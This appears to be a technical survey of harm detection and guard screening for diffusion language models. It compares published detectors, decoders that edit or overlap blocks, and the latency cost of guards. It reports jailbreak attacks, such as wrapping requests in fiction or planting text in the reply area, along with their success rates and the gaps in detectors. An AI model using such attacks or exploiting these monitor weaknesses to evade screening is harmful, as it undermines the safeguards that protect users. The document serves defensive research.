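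The probability of the end token can still be used to detect harmful text later in the run. In one example, Jeung and colleagues wrapped a harmful request in a fantasy story. The model began to comply, but the probability jumped as the text turned harmful, and the model filled the remaining positions with end tokens. Reading this probability at every step takes almost no computation, but a service has to fine-tune a finished model before the probability can be used this way. For LLaDA-1.5, the extra training lowered the average success rate of five attacks from 58.4% to 9.1% and the mathematics score from 46.9 to 44.8.

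DiffuGuard's detector, which Li and colleagues call an audit, needs no training. It is designed for attacks that wrap a request in a template. Before generation, the system runs the bare request through the model once and averages the activations over all positions. It then runs the full prompt, takes the same average at step 1 and calculates

divergence = 1 − (h_bare · h_full) / (‖h_bare‖ ‖h_full‖),

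where h_bare and h_full are the two averages. The result is 0 if they point in the same direction, and it grows as the template pulls the model away from its natural reaction to the request. If the divergence exceeds a threshold, the system blanks out part of the first block and regenerates it.

The system makes this decision only after the block is finished, although it has the necessary numbers at step 1. A service that wanted to stop the reply rather than repair it could do so at step 1 and skip the remaining steps. A harder problem is that the system has to identify which part of the prompt is the bare request. That is easy in a benchmark, where the researchers have both the request and the template, but real users don't label the parts of their prompts.

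Li and colleagues switched off individual parts of DiffuGuard to measure what each contributed. Without the audit and the repair, the success rates of two attacks that plant text in LLaDA's reply area rose from 59.62% to 90.00% and from 51.92% to 98.08%. On WildJailbreak, a collection of ready-made jailbreak prompts, the rate was 21.00% with or without them. The audit therefore seems to help only against the attacks it was designed for, and more than half of those still succeeded. It did not reduce accuracy on school mathematics problems.

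### Scoring every position at every step

A reading at step 1 can't catch harm that first appears at step 6, so the method in *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (Lee, Kim and Han, 2026) compares the activations at each step with a direction associated with harmful text. The result determines how strongly the method steers the blank positions towards safer predictions. After the first block, a small detector also checks the activations. If it flags the block, the system blanks out selected positions in the reply and part of the prompt, then regenerates them with the steering still on.

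Yusuf, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *The Tokens Strike Back*, use a similar score in a method called SADDER. They run the model on a harmful and a safe reply to each of many prompts and average the activations of each group. If a_harm and a_safe are the two averages and m is the midpoint between them, the score of a position with activations h is

s = (h − m) · v, where v = (a_harm − a_safe) / ‖a_harm − a_safe‖.

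A positive score means that h is closer to the harmful average than to the safe one. Suppose each position had only two activations, with a_harm = (3, 1) and a_safe = (1, 1). Then m is (2, 1) and v is (1, 0), and a position with activations (2.6, 4) scores 0.6, so the detector flags it. The 4 doesn't affect the score, despite being far from both averages, because both averages have the same second number.

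The scores come from the same pass that predicts the tokens. In a masked model, SADDER scores only the blank positions, since the filled ones can't change, while in a uniform model it scores every position. If it flags any positions, it then shifts the predictions there away from a stored set of unsafe texts. Otherwise it skips this calculation, which takes more compute than the scoring. Yusuf and colleagues also tried a graded score, which did no better than a yes-or-no score.

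They report a better balance of safety, quality and overhead than earlier methods on both masked and uniform models. Theirs is the only one of these detectors with published evidence on the type of diffusion DiffusionGemma uses. But a score above zero does not correspond to a particular error rate, so a moderation service would have to set its own threshold using labelled replies.

On AdvBench, the defence by Lee and colleagues cut the average success rate of three attacks against Dream-7B from 34.19% to 0.64%. LLaDA with the same defence still produced harmful replies 31.08% of the time. In these experiments, the reply and the block were both 128 tokens long, so the detector that runs after the first block ran after the whole reply and couldn't save any denoising.

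Lee and colleagues also tested blocks of 32 tokens, running the detector after the first quarter of the reply. On LLaDA, the average success rate on three sets of harmful requests fell from 41–50% to 23–26%. On Dream, it fell by only one to three points, from 18–22%. Differences this small mean little because the two language models that judged the replies often disagreed. For one attack on the undefended Dream, Llama Guard 4 classified 64.3% of the replies as harmful and gpt-oss only 7.3%.

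The detector looks accurate. Its AUROC, which measures how well a score separates two groups (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), was 0.988 on LLaDA and 0.992 on Dream. But in the 32-token experiments, 63% to 70% of the attacks that planted text in LLaDA's reply area still succeeded. Either the detector missed many of these attacks or the regenerated text was harmful too, but we can't tell which from the success rates.

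The effect on quality varied just as much. Dream's accuracy on 500 mathematics problems fell from 30.2% to 9.8% in experiments with 128-token blocks, but only from 16.2% to 15.6% with 32-token blocks. LLaDA's accuracy on easier school problems fell from 82.5% to 73.0%.

Lee and colleagues tested DiffuGuard on the same school problems, and it reduced LLaDA's accuracy to 12.7%. Li and colleagues had measured a loss of only about 3 points. The two groups used different settings, and Lee's group, as a rival, may not have chosen the best ones for DiffuGuard. If accuracy depends this heavily on the settings, a service would have to tune such a defence for its own model before trusting either result.

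### When the detector wavers

An early check is less reliable when the model could still either refuse or comply. Li and colleagues found that in LLaDA's first steps on jailbreak prompts, refusal words and compliance words both had high probabilities, at different positions in the same draft. A detector that averages over the draft might give a score close to its threshold and change its verdict at the next step.

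*D²-Monitor* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this wavering to decide when to run a larger probe. At every step, a linear probe on the model's activations gives a margin, which is positive on one side of the decision boundary and negative on the other. A step counts as hesitant if its margin is within a small distance τ of zero. If the number of hesitant steps exceeds a limit, the larger probe makes the decision.

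Suppose τ is 0.5, the limit is 2 and the margins over six steps are 2.1, 0.4, −0.3, 0.2, 1.6 and 1.9. Steps 2, 3 and 4 are hesitant, so the monitor passes the case to the larger probe. That probe reads from the first hesitant step to the last, which here means only those three steps.

The linear probe's F1 score was 10 to 14 points lower on runs with at least one hesitant step than on the others. The score kept falling as the number of hesitant steps grew, with a gap of about 30 points between runs with the fewest and runs with the most. The model's uncertainty about its words, measured by entropy or confidence, was a weaker warning sign than the probe's margin. Entropy would be easier to use because DiffusionGemma's sampler already calculates it at every step, but the margin is probably the better signal.

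Liu and colleagues also compared a probe that used only the last step with probes that used the whole run, either by averaging the activations or by taking a majority vote over the steps. Using the whole run gave better results on most of the four models they tested, which is the best available evidence for reading more than one step. However, the labels in all three datasets describe the prompts rather than the replies, so the experiments measured how well the monitor detects harmful requests. They do not show whether it would detect a harmful sentence on the canvas.

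The monitor has at most 0.93 million parameters, about 0.01% of an 8-billion-parameter model. Running it at every step adds almost no computation, but its final result depends on the number of hesitant steps in the whole run, so it is available only when the block is complete.

### Every step, one early step or the finished block

A service has to decide when to run its guard. DiffusionGemma takes 12 denoising steps on average, so abandoning a harmful canvas after step k saves about 12 − k passes through the network.

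| When the guard runs | Guard calls per canvas | Passes saved when it abandons a canvas |
|---|---|---|
| After every step | About 12 | 11 if it flags step 1, 6 if it flags step 6 |
| After one early step | 1 | 11 at step 1, 9 at step 3 |
| On the finished canvas | 1 | None in this canvas |

The early check can't replace the check on the finished canvas, because a draft that looks harmless at step 1 may still turn into harmful text. Used alone, the early check looks the most efficient, since it takes one call and can save up to 92% of the work on a canvas. A service that runs both checks makes two calls per canvas, and it saves work only if it acts on the early result alone. If an early flag just prompts a closer look at the finished text, all 12 steps still run.

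Checking a canvas only after it is finished still saves work in a long reply, because the model never starts the later canvases if the check stops it. Without reasoning, DiffusionGemma's average reply of 829 tokens takes four canvases, or about 48 passes. If the first canvas is harmful, checking it when it is finished saves 36 of the 48 passes, and checking it at step 1 saves 47. In reasoning mode, with 16 canvases, the same checks save 180 and 191 of 192 passes. An early check therefore matters most for short replies, although those can also take fewer steps, which leaves less to save.

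Most canvases in ordinary traffic are harmless, and an early check on them only adds compute. Suppose 1% of canvases are harmful, the early check catches 80% of these, and each catch saves 11 denoising passes. The check then saves an average of 0.01 × 0.8 × 11 ≈ 0.09 passes per canvas, so it reduces total compute only if it uses less than about a tenth of the compute of one pass. The published probes are far below that limit. A separate guard model with billions of parameters is probably above it, and running one after every step would use even more compute and add false alarms.

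The most sensible arrangement, then, is a cheap probe during denoising and a full guard on the finished canvas. The probe could stop only the clearest cases, with a strict threshold like the 0.9 in A2D, and leave everything else to the full guard. (How long the user waits for that guard is a separate calculation.)

The best step for the probe to act is less clear. Li and colleagues used 64 steps, so their early insertions at steps 1 to 4 fell within the first 6% of the run, less than one step of a 12-step run. The period in which "Sorry" was most effective may therefore be over before DiffusionGemma finishes its first step. A check at step 1 would mainly assess the prompt, while one at step 3 or 4 could assess recognisable text and still save 8 or 9 of the 12 passes. Nobody seems to have measured which is better.

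Most of the evidence comes from small masked models, and most of the systems act later than they could.

| Detector | Steps it reads | When it acts | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeung and colleagues, early stop | The first | After step 1 | LLaDA-1.5 |
| Li and colleagues, audit | The first | After the first block | LLaDA, LLaDA-1.5, Dream, MMaDA |
| Lee and colleagues, block detector | Those of the first block | After the first block | LLaDA, LLaDA-1.5, Dream |
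| Liu and colleagues, hesitation monitor | All | After the last step | Four masked models |
| Yusuf and colleagues, position score | All | At each step in an early window | Masked and uniform models |

Lee and colleagues tested versions of LLaDA and Dream with 7 or 8 billion parameters, running them for 128 steps on 128-token replies, or about one new token per step. DiffusionGemma fills 256 positions in about 12 steps, or about 21 positions per step, so a draft can change much more between two readings. Engineers would have to retrain a detector on DiffusionGemma's own activations and choose a new threshold for these much shorter runs.

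## Decoders that edit accepted tokens or start the next block early

A service can safely send text only once it is final, whatever a detector reports during denoising. The decoder determines when text becomes final, and engineers can run the same model with different decoders. Some decoders fix each token when they accept it, while others can later change tokens that looked finished.

### Masked decoders that never change a token

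In each pass, the standard decoder for masked models fills every blank where the network's most likely token has a probability of at least 0.9. If no blank qualifies, a fallback rule fills the one with the highest probability. Filled positions never change. Makarov, Xu and Kang (2026), in *Fast at the Frontier, Wrong at the Fallback*, recorded every token that this decoder accepted in four models, including LLaDA and two sizes of Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion.

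Each token is final as soon as the decoder accepts it, but the service can't always send it yet. In one answer to a maths problem, the decoder accepted "miles" in the first pass and the "15" before it in a later one. The service can send only the text before the leftmost blank, which Makarov and colleagues call the frontier. With blocks of 128 or 256 tokens, the decoder placed about half of Nemotron's tokens and three quarters of LLaDA's beyond the frontier. A guard can't clear those tokens in advance, because the decoder may later fill in a "never" that reverses their meaning.

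A variant of this decoder fills only an unbroken run of confident positions that starts at the frontier. The text grows only at its right end, which suits a left-to-right guard, but by several tokens at a time. Across 34 combinations of model, task and block length, the variant filled at least 92% as many tokens per pass as the standard decoder. Most positions become confident only when the text to their left is nearly complete. Between 60% and 64% crossed the confidence threshold within seven places of the frontier, and fewer than 1.5% did so 16 places away.

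The variant was also more accurate, raising the smaller Nemotron model's score on school maths problems from 54.5% to 88.1% with 256-token blocks and from 79.1% to 87.6% with 128-token blocks. The standard decoder's fallback rule often accepts the end marker too early, so the rest of the answer has to fit into the space before it.

Left-to-right filling seems to suit newer models especially. In *Rethinking the Generation Order of Block Diffusion Language Models*, Hou and Kwok (2026) found that models trained to write in blocks tend more towards left-to-right order than earlier masked models do, partly because many of the block models started out as autoregressive models.

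### Tolerator: a complete draft that is not final

If the decoder can't change a filled position, an early mistake stays in the text and misleads every later pass. Tian, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Finish First, Perfect Later*, address this with Tolerator, a decoder for LLaDA and Dream that requires no retraining. It first fills the whole reply in the standard way. In each of the K refinement passes that follow, it blanks out a random share of the reply and has the model predict those tokens again, with the remaining tokens as context. The share in pass k is

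0.4 + 0.2 · (1 + cos(πk / K)),

which falls from 0.8 towards 0.4. In a 256-token reply, the first refinement pass replaces up to 204 tokens and the last still replaces up to about 100. Many of them come back unchanged, but nobody can know in advance which ones.

With the same number of passes, Tolerator raised the average score on five benchmarks from 29.0 to 34.6 for Dream and from 21.3 to 24.5 for LLaDA.

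Tolerator is risky for a service that treats "no blanks left" as a sign that the text is finished. In the experiments, the reply had no blanks halfway through the run, just before the model rewrote most of it. Having a guard check the second-to-last draft isn't enough either, because the last pass predicts about 100 tokens independently of each other and can introduce new mismatches. The service therefore has to wait for the last pass, which it can identify because the developer sets the number of passes beforehand, and check the complete reply. This keeps the text from changing after release, but the user sees nothing until the whole reply is ready.

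### LLaDA 2.1: editing within a block and across blocks

Bie, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *LLaDA2.1*, built revision into the model itself. During training, the model learned both to fill blanks and to correct wrong tokens that the researchers had inserted. Its decoder has two thresholds:

- It fills a blank if the network's favourite token has a probability above the filling threshold.
- It replaces a token already in place if the network now prefers a different one, with a probability above the editing threshold.

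Suppose a position holds "dawn" and the network now gives "midnight" a probability of 0.6. The decoder switches to "midnight" if the editing threshold is 0.5, but keeps "dawn" if it is 0.7. The model card, inclusionAI's *llada2.1 flash*, recommends thresholds of 0.7 for filling and 0.5 for editing when quality matters, and 0.5 for filling and 0 for editing when speed matters. With an editing threshold of 0, the decoder keeps a token after a pass only if the network still rates it the most probable.

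After filling the last blank, the decoder runs extra editing passes until one changes nothing or it reaches a limit, which the card suggests setting to 16. In the basic setting, it then commits the block, and the text can't change after that. The default block has 32 tokens, an eighth as many as DiffusionGemma's, so a service that checks and sends one block at a time releases text in shorter pieces.

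An optional setting called Multiple Block Editing removes this guarantee, because it lets the model revise earlier blocks in light of newer ones. It raised the larger model's average score on ten benchmarks from 70.69 to 72.67 but reduced tokens per pass by about 12%. A user might already have read "take two tablets" when the model changes the sentence to "take one tablet" and continues from there. The user's text then differs from the model's, and if the application overwrites the old sentence, the guard has to check the new one as well.

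Bie and colleagues do not give a limit on how far back these edits can reach. A service using this setting must hold the complete reply or impose its own limit. If edits can reach back at most two blocks, for example, block 5 is final once the model has finished block 7.

The successor model can also delete tokens and insert new positions, according to inclusionAI's *LLaDA2.2 flash*. One deletion shifts all the text after it, so a guard can't update its earlier scores by comparing two drafts position by position.

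### Starting the next block early

The last few tokens of a block take a disproportionate number of passes. In *Blurring the Block Boundaries*, Mann, Fhima and colleagues (2026) found that, on a programming benchmark, DiffusionGemma used 22% of its passes on the last fifth of a canvas, which yielded only 10% of the tokens. Their method, B3, also uses those passes to start the next block.

B3 starts the next block when every position in the current one has an entropy of at most τ and the model does not predict the end of the reply. Whenever the sampler accepts a token further to the right than any before, B3 records the highest entropy among the positions to the left of that token, measured one pass earlier. The average of these values is τ, so recorded values of 1.2, 1.9 and 2.0 would give a τ of 1.7. The sampler has thus already accepted new tokens while the text to their left was about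 that uncertain, and the first token of the next block is in a similar position.

On the programming benchmark, DiffusionGemma's median τ was 1.76, which corresponds to about six equally likely candidates at the least certain position. In the median case, the next block started when the sampler had accepted 84% of the canvas, leaving about 41 of the 256 positions open. The smaller version of LLaDA 2.1 typically started the next block only after accepting the whole current one, so the two blocks overlapped mainly during the editing passes at the end.

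| Model | Gain in tokens per second | Gain in tokens per pass | Change in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionGemma | 11.5% | 19.4% | −0.40 points |
| LLaDA 2.1 flash (100 billion parameters) | 13.6% | 15.9% | +0.76 points |
| LLaDA 2.1 mini (16 billion parameters) | 14.5% | 16.3% | −0.28 points |

The gain per second is smaller than the gain per pass, probably because a shared pass processes two blocks. Mann and colleagues caution that the speeds may differ on a server that handles many requests together.

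Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) also overlap blocks. Their method, *FlowBlock*, keeps several blocks of LLaDA 2.1 in progress and starts another when a set share of the newest block's blanks is ready to fill. They report an average of 261 tokens per second, up from 178, for single requests to the mini model. Mann's group, which has a competing method, measured a gain of only 18% for FlowBlock at the same block length on a partly different set of tasks. *Multi-Block Diffusion Language Models* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also has the model work on several neighbouring blocks at once.

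In B3 and FlowBlock, the current block never depends on the next one, so starting the next block early doesn't change the current block's predictions. The current block's text is still final when it is committed. The next block starts from a draft of the current block that may still contain noise, and its sampler corrects the resulting errors later.

B3 assumes that a block fills roughly from left to right, and Mann and colleagues checked this with the rank correlation that Asaria and colleagues had used. For DiffusionGemma, the median over canvases was 0.76 on the programming benchmark and 0.84 on graduate-level science questions. For LLaDA 2.1 mini, the medians were 0.62 and 0.90. Asaria and colleagues had found only 0.43 for DiffusionGemma on similar programming problems, but they averaged over runs instead of taking the median over canvases, which may explain part of the gap.

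The correlation was also higher when Asaria and colleagues grouped the positions of maths answers into larger pieces, at 0.59 for pieces of 4 tokens and 0.91 for pieces of 64. So large pieces of a canvas settle nearly in order, but the words within them don't.

### Rejecting a block whose successor has already started

Suppose DiffusionGemma needs 12 passes for canvas 1 and starts canvas 2 in pass 10. The service sends canvas 1 to the guard after pass 12, and the guard takes as long as two passes to reject it. By then, canvas 2 has been through five passes, all based on the rejected text. The service discards canvas 2 and cuts the cache back to the last approved canvas, as it would without overlap. It also has to delete canvas 2's self-conditioning vectors, which derive from the rejected text too, before it restarts canvas 1 from fresh noise.

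Some of the rejected content could survive if canvas 2 is kept and the sampler adapts it to a new canvas 1. In experiments by Mann and colleagues, DiffusionGemma kept 98% of the tokens it had accepted while the previous canvas was unfinished, though it would probably revise more after a complete rewrite.

The rejection wastes only passes 13 and 14, because passes 10 to 12 had to run for canvas 1 anyway. A server that starts canvas 2 right after the commit, without overlap, would also waste two passes. If the guard rejects 1% of canvases, the average loss is 0.02 passes per canvas, while the overlap saves about two. The loss grows if the guard is so slow that canvas 3 has also started.

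If the guard rejects canvas 2, canvas 1 is unaffected, so the service can still send it. FlowBlock can commit several blocks after the same pass. The service must then release them in order, each only after the guard has approved all the text before it.

When blocks overlap, a probe that averages activations over a whole denoising pass would mix a nearly finished canvas with one that is mostly noise, so engineers would have to score the two separately.

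### Waiting for the commit or releasing from the left

A service could shorten the wait by sending accepted tokens from the left edge of a block before the rest is ready. With a masked decoder that never changes accepted tokens, this is safe as long as the guard has approved the text. Suppose such a decoder fills a 32-token block from left to right in eight passes of four tokens. With early release, the user sees the first words after one pass plus the guard delay, instead of waiting for all eight passes.

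The disadvantages are the same as in ordinary streaming. The service runs the guard eight times per block instead of once, and part of the block may reach the user before the guard detects harm.

With DiffusionGemma, early release can fail even if the guard makes no mistake. Mann and colleagues compared the first token that the sampler accepted at each position with the final one. In ordinary decoding they differed in 633 of 237,496 cases, or 0.27%, which comes to about 0.7 tokens per full canvas. For LLaDA 2.1 mini the share was 2.8%, or about 1.8 tokens per 64-token block. (Mann's group calls withdrawn acceptances "very rare", although Asaria's group counted thousands. Both can be right, since a withdrawn token may return unchanged.)

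If the sampler revises even one token that the service has already sent, the user can receive a sentence the model never wrote. Suppose a draft reads "Never store these two bottles together" and the service sends the first five words. The sampler then revises the sentence to "Always store these two bottles apart", and the service sends the last word. The user reads "Never store these two bottles apart". A guard that checked both of the model's versions would have approved each of them. To catch the error, it would have to check the text the user received.

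Early release may also save less time than expected. DiffusionGemma's sampler never accepts about one position per canvas (0.4%), and the token there becomes available only at the commit. If that position is near the left edge, the service has to hold back nearly the whole canvas until then.

The table assumes that the guard has approved the text and everything before it.

| Decoder | When a token is final | Earliest safe release |
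|---|---|---|
| Standard masked decoder | When the decoder accepts it | All text up to the leftmost blank |
| Tolerator | After the last refinement pass | The complete reply |
| DiffusionGemma | When the model commits the canvas | The whole canvas |
| LLaDA 2.1, basic setting | When the model commits the block | The whole block |
| LLaDA 2.1 with Multiple Block Editing | At the end of the reply, unless the service limits how far back edits reach | The complete reply, or each block once edits can no longer reach it |
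| B3 and FlowBlock | When the model commits its block | Each committed block, in order |

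## How much of the speed advantage survives screening

With most decoders, a service can release text only in whole blocks, so the user waits for the guard once per block. Parallel generation is still worthwhile if it saves more time on each block than the guard adds. Published speeds and guard delays are enough to calculate both, although nobody seems to have timed a complete service with a guard.

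### Published speeds and their conditions

According to The Decoder's description of Google's launch chart, DiffusionGemma generates 1,107 tokens per second on one NVIDIA H100 data-centre GPU, while Gemma 4 26B, the autoregressive model it came from, generates 303. The figure for Gemma 4 includes speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model verifies them in one pass. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* gives the same figure, and 204 without speculative decoding. These figures make DiffusionGemma 3.7 times as fast as Gemma 4 with speculative decoding and 5.4 times as fast as Gemma 4 without it.

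Inception's *Introducing Mercury 2.5*, from September 2026, gives the same figure of 1,107 tokens per second for Mercury 2.5, the model before Mercury 3. Inception names neither the GPU nor the number of requests the server was handling. It claimed 1,009 tokens per second for the older Mercury 2, according to The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model*.

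| Model | Tokens per second | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionGemma at launch | 1,107 | One H100, one request |
| DiffusionGemma in the later report | 1,479 | One H100, one request, average of seven benchmarks |
| DiffusionGemma in vLLM | 1,008 or 1,288 | One H100 or one newer H200, one request |
| Gemma 4 26B with speculative decoding | 303 | One H100, one request |
| Gemma 4 26B without it | 204 | One H100, one request |
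| Mercury 2.5 | 1,107 | "Widely-available NVIDIA GPUs" |
| Mercury 2, its maker's claim | 1,009 | NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs |
| Mercury 2, measured by Google | 600 | Through a public interface |

The 1,479 tokens per second, which Google rounds to 1,500, is a third higher than the launch figure. Google doesn't explain the rise, but faster software and a different mix of tests are likely reasons. Speed also varies by task. With reasoning turned off, DiffusionGemma wrote 732 tokens per second on instruction-following prompts and 1,981 on short programming exercises.

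The two figures for Mercury 2 can both be right, because a public interface gets slower when it is busy. Still, a customer may get only 60% of the advertised speed. Not every diffusion model is fast, either. Google timed LLaDA 2.1 flash at 375 tokens per second on eight newer GPUs, and a 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model at 49 on one H100. Both ran at a higher numerical precision than DiffusionGemma, which typically reduces speed by a factor of about 1.5.

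### Why the gain shrinks on a busy server

To write a token, a GPU loads the model's weights from memory and then calculates with them. When an autoregressive model serves one user, loading takes most of the time and the GPU's compute units are mostly idle. DiffusionGemma uses those idle units to process 256 positions per load. A pass takes 13.56 ms, about 2.8 times as long as a pass of plain Gemma 4, but yields 19.74 tokens on average. Dividing 19.74 by 2.8 gives the sevenfold speed-up Google reports over plain Gemma 4.

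With many users, an autoregressive server keeps its compute units busy by loading the model's weights once and calculating the next token for everyone. The amount of calculation then limits the speed, and DiffusionGemma needs much more of it. It processes every position 13 times, in 12 denoising steps and a commit pass, while plain autoregressive decoding processes each token once.

Google found that Gemma 4 overtakes DiffusionGemma in total output at about 32 simultaneous requests. That number may change, since Google had not yet tuned DiffusionGemma for large batches. But O'Donoghue and Flennerhag had warned at launch that DiffusionGemma could cost more to run in a busy cloud service.

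Some installations will never handle many requests at once. vLLM's deployment guide, *Google/diffusiongemma-26B-A4B-it*, tells developers to allow at most four. The server reserves memory for 256 × 262,144 ≈ 67 million probabilities per request, and a higher limit makes it run out of memory.

Speculative decoding can lose its advantage in the same way. *ChainFlow* (2026) describes a method that was 1.85 times as fast as plain decoding for one request, but only 0.45 times as fast for 128 at once. Two other methods in the same test, which verify fewer tokens per pass, were faster than plain decoding at every load.

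NVIDIA also aims its diffusion model at lightly loaded machines. *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion* (2026) reports 277 tokens per second for one request on a workstation GPU, 3.5 times the autoregressive speed. The model reaches this speed by drafting text through diffusion and then verifying it autoregressively. A verified token should never change, so an ordinary streaming guard could probably screen this output.

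Tian and colleagues, who built FlowBlock, measured how the speed of diffusion decoders changes with load. D2F, an earlier method that also works on several blocks at once, fell from 113 tokens per second with one request to a total of 89 with 32 requests, and the average request took 203 seconds. FlowBlock reached a total of 1,471 tokens per second with 32 requests, or about 46 per user. At that speed a 32-token block takes 0.7 s to write, so the load has already removed the speed advantage, and a guard delay of 50 ms would hardly matter.

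Waiting times on a shared server also differ between users. *Serving Masked Diffusion LLMs* (2026) examined LLaDA with D2F on one H200 and found that tests that cut replies off before 320 tokens understate these differences. The calculations below therefore apply to a machine with one or very few users.

### One reply of 1,024 tokens

A reply of 1,024 tokens fills four DiffusionGemma blocks. The times in this example are arithmetic on the launch speeds, and they leave out the network and the processing of the prompt. Without a guard, the two models need

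- DiffusionGemma: 1,024 / 1,107 ≈ 0.93 s, or 0.231 s per block
- Gemma 4: 1,024 / 303 ≈ 3.38 s.

Suppose a guard takes g = 50 ms per block, an invented but plausible value. If the model waits for each verdict before starting the next block, the reply takes 4 · (0.231 + g) ≈ 1.13 s. If it writes the next block during the check, as in SentGuard, only the last check adds time, and the reply takes 4 · 0.231 + g ≈ 0.98 s. For Gemma 4, the calculation assumes that the guard adds no delay.

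The table shows when the user has received each quarter of the reply.

| Tokens received | DiffusionGemma, waiting for each check | DiffusionGemma, writing during the check | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.28 s | 0.28 s | 0.84 s |
| 512 | 0.56 s | 0.51 s | 1.69 s |
| 768 | 0.84 s | 0.74 s | 2.53 s |
| 1,024 | 1.13 s | 0.98 s | 3.38 s |

DiffusionGemma's advantage falls from 3.7 times to 3.0 if it waits and to 3.5 if it doesn't. In the waiting arrangement, it disappears when the guard takes as long as the model saves on a block:

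256 / 303 − 256 / 1,107 ≈ 0.845 − 0.231 ≈ 0.61 s.

This break-even delay is the same for any reply length as long as every block is full. If the model keeps writing during the check, the delay rises to about 0.79 s for this reply. With several copies of the guard, the service could check different blocks at the same time, which would raise the break-even delay to 2.45 s, the full difference between 0.93 s and 3.38 s, but would require more hardware.

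Assuming no guard delay for Gemma 4 slightly favours that model. At 303 tokens per second, SentGuard would fall behind by 3 ms per 10-token piece, or about 0.34 s over the whole reply. With 25-token pieces, it would keep up and add only 36 ms at the end.

A faster model loses a larger share of its speed to the same guard. At 1,479 tokens per second, DiffusionGemma would write the reply in 0.69 s. Waiting for four 50 ms checks would raise that to 0.89 s and cut its speed advantage from 4.9 times to 3.8. A model that waited for the guard after every block could not deliver more than 256 / 0.05 = 5,120 tokens per second, however fast it generated text.

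Running the same 50 ms guard after each of the 12 denoising steps, instead of only on the finished block, would take 0.60 s per block. That is almost exactly the break-even delay, so it would eliminate nearly all of the speed advantage.

The margin is also smaller for hard text. With the commit pass, a block that uses all 48 permitted steps takes about 0.66 s, leaving only 0.18 s for the guard.

Short replies also leave less time for screening. A 300-token reply needs two blocks, the second mostly empty, which lowers the break-even delay to about 0.26 s. For replies under about 70 tokens, Gemma 4 finishes before DiffusionGemma completes its first block, even without a guard. Both estimates slightly understate DiffusionGemma's speed, because it tends to need fewer steps for a partly filled canvas.

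DiffusionGemma writes shorter replies than Gemma 4, averaging 829 tokens against 1,816 over Google's seven benchmarks without reasoning. At the speeds in the later report, these replies take 0.55 s and 5.99 s, a speed advantage of 10.9 times. Four checks of 50 ms each would reduce it to 8.0 times. Faster generation accounts for a factor of 5.0 in the original advantage, and shorter replies for a factor of 2.2. The shorter replies also scored lower on most of the benchmarks.

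### Time to first text

DiffusionGemma shows the user nothing until it has finished the first block and the guard has approved it, which takes 0.231 + 0.05 ≈ 0.28 s. Gemma 4 can deliver a checked sentence of 25 tokens after 25 / 303 + 0.05 ≈ 0.13 s. DiffusionGemma therefore takes twice as long to show any text, although it finishes the reply three times as fast. Gemma 4's lead lasts only 0.15 s, because DiffusionGemma then delivers 256 tokens at once.

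A faster guard can't remove this difference, because most of the 0.28 s is writing time. A block that needs fewer steps would help. At the average step counts from Google's benchmarks without reasoning, the first block would be ready after about 0.12 s for school arithmetic (7.5 steps) and 0.26 s for competitive programming (18.5 steps), including the commit pass.

Measured waits are longer than these estimates. vLLM compared the two models on one H100 with one request at a time, and the figures include the time spent processing the prompt.

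| | Gemma 4 without speculative decoding | DiffusionGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | 53 ms | 489 ms |
| Average time for a complete request | 2.87 s | 0.88 s |
| Output over the whole test | 199 tokens per second | 375 tokens per second |

The first block took 489 ms, more than twice as long as the launch speed would suggest. Prompt processing can't explain much of the difference, because Gemma 4's 53 ms also includes it. With a 50 ms guard, the first block would reach the user after about 0.54 s, while Gemma 4's first sentence of 25 tokens would arrive after about 0.22 s.

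The size of the speed advantage in the table also depends on the measure. DiffusionGemma finished its requests 3.3 times as fast, but its output per second was only 1.9 times as high. The factors differ because its replies were shorter, about 330 tokens compared with 571 (both calculated by multiplying output rate by request time). vLLM also lists a speed of 1,282 tokens per second within a request, which appears to exclude the wait for the first block.

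For someone reading on a screen, the wait for the first words matters more than the total time, because people read a few words per second and both models write much faster than that. The shorter total time is more useful when another program needs the complete reply, such as a coding tool that can't run a function until all of it is written.

### Measured guard delays

The 50 ms in the example is close to what fast guards achieve. Yu and colleagues measured an average of 36 ms per call for SentGuard. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) presents ResponseGuard, a 2-billion-parameter guard for text and images. It took 67.6 ms per verdict on an RTX A6000 workstation GPU, and an image added 88 ms.

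Some guards write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Na timed one of these, the 3-billion-parameter GuardReasoner-VL, on the same GPU. It wrote about 238 tokens per verdict and took a median of 10.12 s.

The next table applies these delays to the 1,024-token reply, which Gemma 4 generates in 3.38 s. The row for a per-token guard uses the 2.4 to 9.5 ms per decision reported by Kavumba and colleagues, and assumes the guard scores the 256 tokens of each block one after another.

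| Guard | Delay per block | Total if the model waits | Total if the model writes during the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | 0.036 s | 1.07 s | 0.96 s |
| ResponseGuard | 0.068 s | 1.20 s | 0.99 s |
| ResponseGuard with an image | 0.156 s | 1.55 s | 1.08 s |
| Per-token guard, one token after another | 0.61 to 2.43 s | 3.38 to 10.65 s | 2.69 to 9.96 s |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 10.12 s | 41.4 s | 40.7 s |

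Guards that classify a block in one pass preserve most of the speed advantage of parallel denoising. If the model waits while a per-token guard processes the block one token at a time, the guard eliminates that advantage even at its fastest. A per-token guard can avoid this by scoring the whole block in one pass.

These totals are rough. Yu and colleagues measured SentGuard on replies that averaged 160 tokens, and rereading a 1,024-token reply would probably take longer. The guards also ran on different hardware, and none of the figures includes the time checks spend waiting behind other users' checks.

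Queues for the guard may be shorter when it screens whole blocks. A service that screens a reply in SentGuard's 10-token pieces calls the guard about 103 times, which takes 3.7 s at 36 ms per call. Screening the same reply as four blocks takes four calls, or 0.14 s. One guard could therefore serve many more diffusion users, although each call would process more text.

A reasoning guard would be too slow for this arrangement even on a newer GPU than the one Na used. If it wrote its 238 tokens at Gemma 4's 303 tokens per second, a verdict would still take 0.79 s, which is longer than the break-even delay if the model waits and about equal to it if the model keeps writing.

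Any service that relies on such a guard has the same problem, whichever model writes the reply. If GuardReasoner-VL checked only the complete reply, the user would wait 11.0 s with DiffusionGemma and 13.5 s with Gemma 4, so DiffusionGemma would shorten the wait by only 18%.

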